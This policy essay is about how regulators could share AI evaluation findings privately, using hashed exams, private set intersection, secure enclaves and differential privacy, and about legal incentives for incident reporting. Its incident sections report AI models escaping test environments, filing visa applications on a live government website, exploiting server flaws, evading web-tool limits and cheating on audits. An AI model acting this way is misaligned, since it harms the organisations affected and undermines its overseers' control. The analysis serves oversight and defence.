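Hashes can also protect exam answers that would be dangerous to publish. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing questions on subjects such as bioterrorism with only the hashes of the correct answers. A regulator could put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches. The regulator has to be able to compute the hashes, so a secret random number would not work here. The paper instead suggests a deliberately slow hash function that allows about one guess a minute on one processor core. The question is also mixed into each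 hash, so an attacker has to start again for every answer.

This method works only if each answer is exact and hard to guess, such as the standard name of an obscure chemical. It becomes less secure as models get better at guessing. If the right answer is among a model's 100 best guesses, an attacker using a single processor core could find it in under two hours.

### Finding the flaws that two regulators share

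Commitments hide a result only until someone reveals it, but for some findings, regulators may never want to reveal most of what they know. Suppose Britain and Japan each have a list of ways to get around models' safeguards, and want to learn only which entries are on both lists. A match would be good evidence that a flaw is real, and the two teams would know they could safely discuss it.

Private set intersection is a group of methods for finding such matches. Swapping hashes of the entries would not be enough, because each side could hash every flaw it could think of and look for it on the other's list. A better method has each side add a secret of its own:

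1. Both institutes use the same public formula to turn each flaw's reference number into a very large number, x.
2. Britain chooses a secret number a and sends Japan xᵃ for each of its flaws. Japan chooses a secret number b and sends xᵇ for each of its own.
3. Each side raises the numbers it received to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.
4. A flaw on both lists now appears as the same number on each, because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ. Flaws on only one list have no match.

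They do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, which makes it impractical to work back to x. Japan can't test a guess on its own either, because it doesn't know a. Each side learns the matches and the length of the other's list.

But the method can't stop an institute from listing flaws it hasn't found. If a shared catalogue had 500 flaws, Japan could enter all 500 and learn which ones Britain had found. Revealing only the number of matches would not solve this. Bricman points out, in discussing hashed exams, that an attacker could change one entry, ask again and see whether the total fell. Institutes would need to limit the length of lists and the number of comparisons, and let an auditor check afterwards that the entries were genuine.

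FCInet, a network of tax and financial crime agencies, uses a similar tool called ma3tch, which turns each agency's records into pseudonymised filters. Other agencies can look for matches without putting the records in a central database. The EU's financial intelligence units use the tool for "hit/no-hit" searches, according to IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live*. After a hit, investigators can ask for the underlying file in the usual way.

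No AI testing institute appears to compare its findings this way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists privacy-preserving ways to share incidents as something to develop. The main obstacle is probably inconsistent descriptions rather than the cryptography. Suspects can be matched by name and date of birth, but two institutes may describe the same jailbreak in completely different words, and an exact match would miss it. The institutes would first have to agree on a catalogue of flaws.

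### Running a secret test on a secret model

When an institute tests a model through the developer's ordinary service, its questions go to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them or accidentally train a later model on them. The institute could ask for a copy of the model instead, but developers rarely agree because a leak could expose their most valuable trade secret.

Remote execution is a compromise in which the institute sends its test to wherever the model is, the developer runs it, and only the agreed result comes back. This protects the model, but the institute has to trust the developer to run the right test on the right model and not to keep a copy of the questions.

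A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. It is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test in one works:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which let it sign messages that nobody else can forge.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
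3. The chip hashes the enclave's software and signs the hash. The institute and the developer each check that it matches the software they approved, a step called attestation.
4. The institute sends in its encrypted test, and the developer sends in its encrypted model.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed output. It then shuts down, which destroys the key.

Attestation shows which program is running, but that program could still copy the questions and send them out, so both sides need to read the code first. If part of the code is secret, the enclave can limit that part to a list of approved operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data anywhere.

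### From GPT-2 to Gemini

AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried an enclave in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that they used harmless stand-ins: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and most of the rest was spent agreeing on what to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code but not its questions.

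In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. The Singapore institute used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

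The enclave added less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort. They also acknowledge several gaps:

- Some of Google's code remained secret and outside the list of approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system and get exactly the same hash.
- Google's own service checked and signed the attestation.

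Google owned the model and also ran the cloud that hosted the test. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against the user, so the evaluators had to trust Google considerably more than the term "double-blind" suggests. The pilot was still a real improvement over sending Google the questions in plain text.

A foreign regulator that took no part in a test has to trust someone else's score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the enclave sign a statement that ties the score to hashes of the exact model and test. The statement goes into a public log. Japan could then confirm that Britain's score came from Model M and the test Britain had committed to, without seeing the model or the test. After launch, another enclave could prove to users that they were talking to the model that was tested.

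Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on a small Llama model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave they used had no graphics chip, which made it slow and expensive:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| The same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

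The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics chip accounted for most of the remaining increase. The model also had to be compressed to fit in the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version. A regulator could mistake such a drop for a real difference in ability. Google's pilot avoided much of the expense by using a graphics chip with its own enclave.

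Developing these systems costs far more than running a single test. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant for OpenMined's work on enclaves and model evaluation. NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) argue that the method will be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. Model M's test would be a cybersecurity test for a government body, but it would be much harder to run this way. The Gemini test used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. Model M also has to attack a whole simulated network, which would have to fit inside the protected system.

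If the enclave released only a score, nobody could check whether Model M had cheated. This is a serious problem because models often cheated in Dreadnode's audit. AVERI's staff avoided it by decrypting and judging Gemini's answers themselves. The British institute could do the same with Model M's transcripts, but it would then hold the hazardous detail again. For foreign regulators, it might be better to run a cheating monitor inside the enclave and release its result with the score.

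### When the chip gives up its secrets

Enclaves also have known weaknesses. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker could then run an unprotected program and still pass the attestation checks for NVIDIA's graphics chips. Intel told the researchers that a software update could not fix the problem on existing processors. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of the technology's protections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not currently realistic.

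Some attacks don't require physically tampering with the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from an older AMD server chip using software alone.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as damaging. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that one of them would have let a malicious insider at Meta add code after the chip had hashed the software, so the signed hash would still have looked normal.

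Security therefore depends heavily on who controls the building. Institutes should use a machine in a guarded data centre that belongs to neither the developer nor the evaluator, and accept attestations only from specific chips they know are in that data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain networks are introducing similar checks. Running the same test on several makes of chip would make a score harder to forge, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also make a leak more likely, because one compromised chip is enough to expose both the model and the test.

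These precautions could be adequate between Britain and Japan, which mostly trust each other. They would be much weaker between the United States and China if either had to trust a machine in the other's territory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Why a count of five developers gives them away

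Governments could publish only totals instead of exchanging files. Suppose the testing network announces how many of the five leading developers, A to E, had a model escape from a test last quarter. A has said publicly that it reported nothing.

The table shows how many different groups of developers could be behind each total. B is one of the developers that reported an escape.

| Published count | Possible groups if nobody knows about A | Possible groups once A is ruled out | Possible groups from B's point of view |
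|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

If the count is 4, everyone can name the four developers that had escapes. If it is 1, B learns that its three remaining rivals had none. Even with a count of 3, the chance that any particular one of the other four had an escape rises from 60% to 75%, assuming all were initially equally likely to have had one.

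The developers could hide their individual answers from the network, but the total would still expose the developers. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes two ways to add up private data, one using enclaves and the other cryptography, but both are designed to protect each person's contribution to the total.

Statisticians protect each participant's answer by adding random noise to the total. Under the usual standard, differential privacy, changing one participant's answer must not change the probability of any published result by more than a factor of e^ε. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection.

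For a count, the publisher can draw a random number z from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε and add it to the true total. The probability density of z is:

f(z) = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|)

The noise follows a curve that peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One developer can change the true count by at most 1, and shifting the curve by 1 changes its height at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, so the noise meets the standard.

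The typical size of the noise, measured by its standard deviation, is √2/ε. The next table compares the size of the noise with the protection it gives B. The figures are for the worst case, in which an outsider knows what everyone else reported and starts out 50% sure that B had an escape.

| ε | How sure the outsider could become about B | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the rounded count is right, if the true count is 3 |
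|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 14.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.8 | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.4 | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.7 | 63% |

With ε at 0.1, B is well protected, but the published count is too noisy to be useful. A true count of 3 could easily be published as −9 or 15, even though only counts from 0 to 5 are possible. Even if all five developers' answers changed, the probability of any published figure would change by at most a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, so readers could barely tell a quarter with no escapes from one in which every developer had one.

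With ε at 2, the rounded count is usually right, but the outsider can become 88% sure about B. The settings in between are a poor compromise. At 1, the outsider can be 73% sure, yet the published count is wrong about three times in five. Publishing every quarter weakens privacy further, because the values of ε add up.

The same method works well for large groups. If 400 of 5,000 hospitals reported an incident with an AI agent, noise with ε at 0.1 would typically change the total by about 3.5%. Regulators should use it for hospitals and other businesses that use AI, but not for the handful of frontier developers. For those developers, regulators should share names with other governments in confidence and give the public a description of the problem without a count. California's emergency office will face the same choice when it writes its first anonymised summary of incidents.

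### Which parts of Model M's file could stay hidden?

| Layer of the file | Most useful technique | What a foreign regulator would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A commitment made before launch | Proof that the institute did not change its verdict later |
| Scores | Commitments by both institutes, or a signed result from an enclave | A fair comparison, and evidence of which model and test produced the score |
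| Test method | An enclave | Its own result on a test it cannot read |
| Elicitation | Private set intersection, with a shared catalogue | Knowledge that both institutes have found the same technique |
| Transcripts and any working exploit | A commitment, or a monitor inside an enclave | Proof that the evidence existed, or a verdict on cheating |
| Internals | An enclave | Test results without access to the model's weights |

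Institutes could start using commitments now, since these require only free software and a public place to post the hashes. Enclaves are worth developing for private benchmarks, but institutes should not yet rely on them to protect a working exploit from the machine's owner.

Engineers building a defence still need to see hazardous detail, even when regulators use these techniques. Each technique gives only the answer to a question that both sides agreed in advance, but engineers need to examine an attack, work out why it succeeds and try things nobody had thought of.

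Suppose a rival developer wants to know whether its filters would stop the jailbreaks that worked on Model M. An enclave could run the filters against Britain's 40 hidden jailbreaks and report that they blocked 31. The developer would usefully learn that it had a problem, but its engineers would need to see the nine that got through to fix it properly. If the enclave released those nine, they would no longer be secret, so Britain would have to decide which engineers it trusted and show the prompts only to them.

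## Will developers be candid if their reports travel?

Encryption and redaction can protect only what someone has recorded and shared. Developers run most of the tests and hold most of the logs, so they largely decide what reaches a regulator. As Hoefer points out, a candid incident report states what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers could use this information to prevent the next failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to prove that the company was at fault. The federal practices of October 2026 add to this dilemma by encouraging developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and write up root causes, which a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for.

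One developer's candour can quickly help another find problems. In July, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which Claude had got out of the test environment. That is about one in 47,000 runs, so Anthropic would probably not have found them without a reason to look. It published the results just over a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

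A developer can also lose its foreign customers because of a finding. The US government restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. A journalist interviewed by PBS said the finding came from Amazon researchers working on Fable 5, and that many security experts who saw their report thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same things.

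A safe harbour would not have helped Anthropic in June. A government can promise not to punish a company for its past conduct, but it can't sensibly promise to leave a model on sale if it thinks the model is dangerous. Model M's developer would have the same worry, because an honest report could delay the launch or keep the model out of foreign markets even though the developer has done nothing wrong.

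### The visa applications

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications that its model had filed on the department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. The next day Anthropic published a report and gave details of several incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

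Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had done very little harm. It did not name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to.

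The task force called the same events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Company lawyers would notice the word "fraudulent", since fraud normally requires an intent to deceive. The task force also said all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents, repair the harm, and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. It called this "not optional", but cited no law requiring it and no penalty for refusing.

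Anthropic had come forward itself, and other developers will have noticed the response. But the criticism had some basis, because nobody at the company had spotted the May application for about four months, and Philadelphia's police complained of a similar delay over the false murder tip. Even with a safe harbour, a company can't report something it hasn't noticed.

### Threats with legal force, promises without it

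The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had been investigating AI companies since the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It was looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

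The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. So he wants companies to report their incidents while running an agency that is investigating them over incidents. Aviation separates these roles by having NASA receive pilots' reports, so that the FAA can't use them as evidence.

Developers may not trust the technical staff who act as intermediaries either, because they can't be sure who else will hear what they disclose. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the US testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)).

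The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

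The task force had become more conciliatory by its 12 November meeting, where members discussed legal protection for critical services that report attacks, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) adds that the task force urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith.

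Under a memorandum dated 7 December, agencies should review their rules and suggest how companies could report incidents at less legal risk, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*. The memorandum covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies must still fix the flaws they report.

| Step | What it involves | Legal force |
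|---|---|---|
| Task force's demand, 9 October | Immediate disclosure of incidents | The task force cited no law and no penalty |
| FTC's subpoenas and demands for testimony, October | Documents and sworn answers | The FTC can ask a court to enforce them |
| Task force's advice, 12 November | At least 12 months of regulatory flexibility | Advice to agencies, which companies can't enforce |
| Deadlines under the companies' accord with the White House, 3 December | Steps such as hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month | None, because the accord is nonbinding |
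| Memorandum, 7 December | A review of agencies' rules on liability | Directs agencies, but protects companies only once the agencies act |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) is the source for the 3 December deadlines. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody can sue over it.

A developer that reports an incident this month faces a real investigation with only the prospect of protection. Agencies have up to 12 months to prepare their measures, according to 정 (2026), *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*. Unless they make the protection retroactive, a company with something embarrassing to report has a reason to wait until the terms are clear. Agencies could remove that reason by announcing now that any protection will cover reports made since 7 December.

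It is also unclear how far the easing covers AI developers. Reuters and Newsroom America describe the November advice as help for critical services and companies affected by AI-driven attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, says the advice covers AI companies that report, but the other two accounts are more reliable. The December memorandum seems broader, since 정 describes it as covering individuals and companies that report flaws or incidents. The argument for protecting a hospital attacked by an AI agent is much stronger than for protecting the company that built the agent.

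### How much protection would it take?

Threats and promises work better together. To see why, suppose an incident would cost a developer $100 million in fines and damages if it became known, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it. Hiding it has an expected cost of $20 million, while reporting it costs the full $100 million, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet.

In general, such a company reports when

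(1 − w) × L < p × (L + H)

L is the cost of the incident if it becomes known, w is the share of that cost that the government waives for companies that report, p is the chance that outsiders find out anyway, and H is an extra penalty for hiding it.

| Situation, with L at $100 million | Expected cost of hiding | Waiver needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of discovery, no penalty for hiding | $20 million | More than 80% |
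| 20% chance of discovery, $200 million penalty | $60 million | More than 40% |
| 50% chance of discovery, $200 million penalty | $150 million | None |

In the first row, the company reports only if the incident will then cost it less than hiding it used to. The safe harbour brings in information but gives the company less reason to prevent the next incident. In the second row, the company will report even if it still has to pay almost $60 million, so the government can offer a fairly generous waiver and still deter incidents more strongly than before. In the third row, the company reports without any waiver.

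This leaves out reputation, conscience and the fact that companies can only guess at p. But it suggests that the White House was wrong to treat its October threat and November promise as substitutes. A penalty for concealment, written into law by Congress, would make a modest safe harbour work much better. So would measures that help outsiders find incidents, such as protection for independent researchers.

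### Does fear really keep developers quiet?

People who want more protection say that fear of penalties keeps those who know most from speaking up. Aviation's experience supports them, since pilots file thousands of reports a month under a programme that waives many penalties. DiMolfetta (2026), *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reports that 35 industry groups made a similar case for renewing the liability protections in the 2015 cyber-sharing law. The groups probably believe their argument, but companies would welcome lower liability even if it didn't make them share more.

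The AI record is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. The Express Tribune reports that after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI and other firms revealed a series of other breakouts, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could slow detection or a wish to avoid bad headlines, and legal protection would do little about either of those.

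Developers also fear retaliation that a safe harbour may not cover. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic warned that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could lead to selective investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions and visa action against its staff (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning isn't strong evidence that retaliation will happen, but it does show that Anthropic's lawyers thought investors should know about the possibility.

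Hospitals offer some evidence that openness can reduce lawsuits even without immunity. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that monthly lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme may explain only part of the drop. The result also may not carry over to AI companies, because an injured patient may accept an apology and a payment, but a state attorney general suing a company has different aims.

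It is easier to study whether developers keep voluntary promises than whether fear of their reports being passed on makes them less candid. In July 2023, AI companies began making commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks with governments and each other. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight of these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. The scores are based on what the companies had made public, so they can't distinguish a company that shares its findings privately from one that doesn't share them.

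Developers' written plans scored worse. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, against 65 criteria drawn largely from other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The standard was demanding, since even a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. A poor framework doesn't prove that a company hides its findings, and neither study measured how often that happens.

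These results and the late disclosures of 2026 are a fairly good reason not to rely on promises alone. They are weaker evidence about whether a safe harbour would do better. Developers made the 2023 commitments with no new legal protection and no penalty for breaking them, so the lack of either could explain why the commitments fell short.

### What immunity would give up

The Trump administration has chosen liability as its main tool for AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Waiving liability for companies that report would weaken the tool the government chose instead of regulation.

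That tool is already uncertain because few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful a developer has to be, and the customer who deployed the agent may share the blame. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators to make developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, to give them more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

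Some people want strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that it might not work, and could discourage open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. But it would make candour less risky. A frank account of what the engineers knew can decide an ordinary negligence case, but it does much less damage under strict liability because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. The company would still have a reason to hide that its model caused the harm.

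Secrecy can also protect the regulator from scrutiny. The Fed knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before the bank failed, and the public couldn't see how little the Fed had done about them. An AI agency that receives confidential reports could be just as slow. Developers would have little reason to complain, and nobody else would know.

### Protecting the report but not the logs

A better rule would protect the report that a company writes for the regulator, but leave the underlying facts and conduct open to investigation. EU competition law already does roughly this for companies that confess to a cartel. Under a 2014 directive, national courts can't order anyone to disclose a company's written confession to people suing for damages. The protection doesn't cover evidence that exists regardless of the investigation, such as old emails between the cartel's members.

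In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, the rule would keep OpenAI's report to a regulator out of court. California could still demand the original logs, question the engineers, and ask why the company let training continue after its team noticed unusual communications in May. The only disadvantage to OpenAI of writing a frank report would be that it might help investigators know where to look.

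The hardest question is whether investigators may use evidence that a report leads them to. If they may not, a company could put its worst evidence beyond reach by mentioning it in a report. Allowing them to use it means that a report shows prosecutors where to look. For AI incidents, the second danger seems easier to accept, because a regulator can offset it with a lower penalty for companies that report promptly. The lower penalty shouldn't apply to deliberate or reckless conduct.

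The rule also depends on developers keeping their logs. A developer can delete millions of pages of agents' records as routine housekeeping, and the protected report might then be the only account left. Congress or the states would therefore have to require developers to preserve records after an incident, with a serious penalty for destroying them, or the compromise would amount to immunity.

### What the public would learn

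People who bear the risk may never hear about it. Anthropic's October report did not name the State Department, and the public learned of the visa applications because a department official spoke to Axios. That omission did no obvious harm, and naming an organisation with an unfixed flaw could invite attacks. But if an agent had read patients' medical records, those patients would need to know even if the hospital preferred to keep quiet.

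A company should therefore get protection only if it also tells the people it has harmed. Everyone else can usually wait until the flaw is fixed, and then read an account of what the model did and what has changed. The regulator's conduct needs a separate check. An independent inspector could read the confidential reports, compare them with what officials did in response, and publish any failure to act without revealing which company sent which report.

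The October demand was better on this point than a promise of leniency alone, because the task force told Anthropic to be open with both the affected organisations and the public. Agencies should keep that condition in their new rules.

### A promise that stops at the border

An American safe harbour can't bind the EU AI Office, a court in Tokyo or a British plaintiff. The December memorandum can't even bind California, whose attorney general is already suing OpenAI. If the US government forwards a protected report to the EU and the report shows that the developer broke the AI Act, the developer could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that expects this will disclose less in its report to the US government too.

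European competition authorities have had to solve the same problem among themselves. Under a 2004 notice, one authority may pass a company's confession to another if the company consents or has also confessed to the recipient. Otherwise, the recipient must promise in writing not to use the confession, or anything it finds afterwards, to punish the company. This works among authorities that apply the same EU law. An American agency could ask the AI Office for a similar promise. The office would probably refuse, and should, if the incident had hurt Europeans, but it might well agree for near misses and incidents that harmed nobody in Europe.

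Developers would find it easier to share reports with AISI, because it can't fine anyone. AISI would still need to promise not to pass a report to British agencies that can.

Developers and regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by splitting the report in two. Foreign regulators mainly need to know what the model did, how it got past its limits, how to spot the same behaviour and how likely it is to recur. Plaintiffs and prosecutors care more about who at the company knew, when they knew and why they carried on. The technical part could go abroad at once, while the account of the company's decisions could stay with the authority that promised to protect it.

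The split would keep some useful information from other developers, such as the fact that engineers had seen odd communications in May and dismissed them. But the technical part could describe the warning sign and its date without saying who dismissed it, and a foreign regulator could start looking for the same sign the day it received that part.
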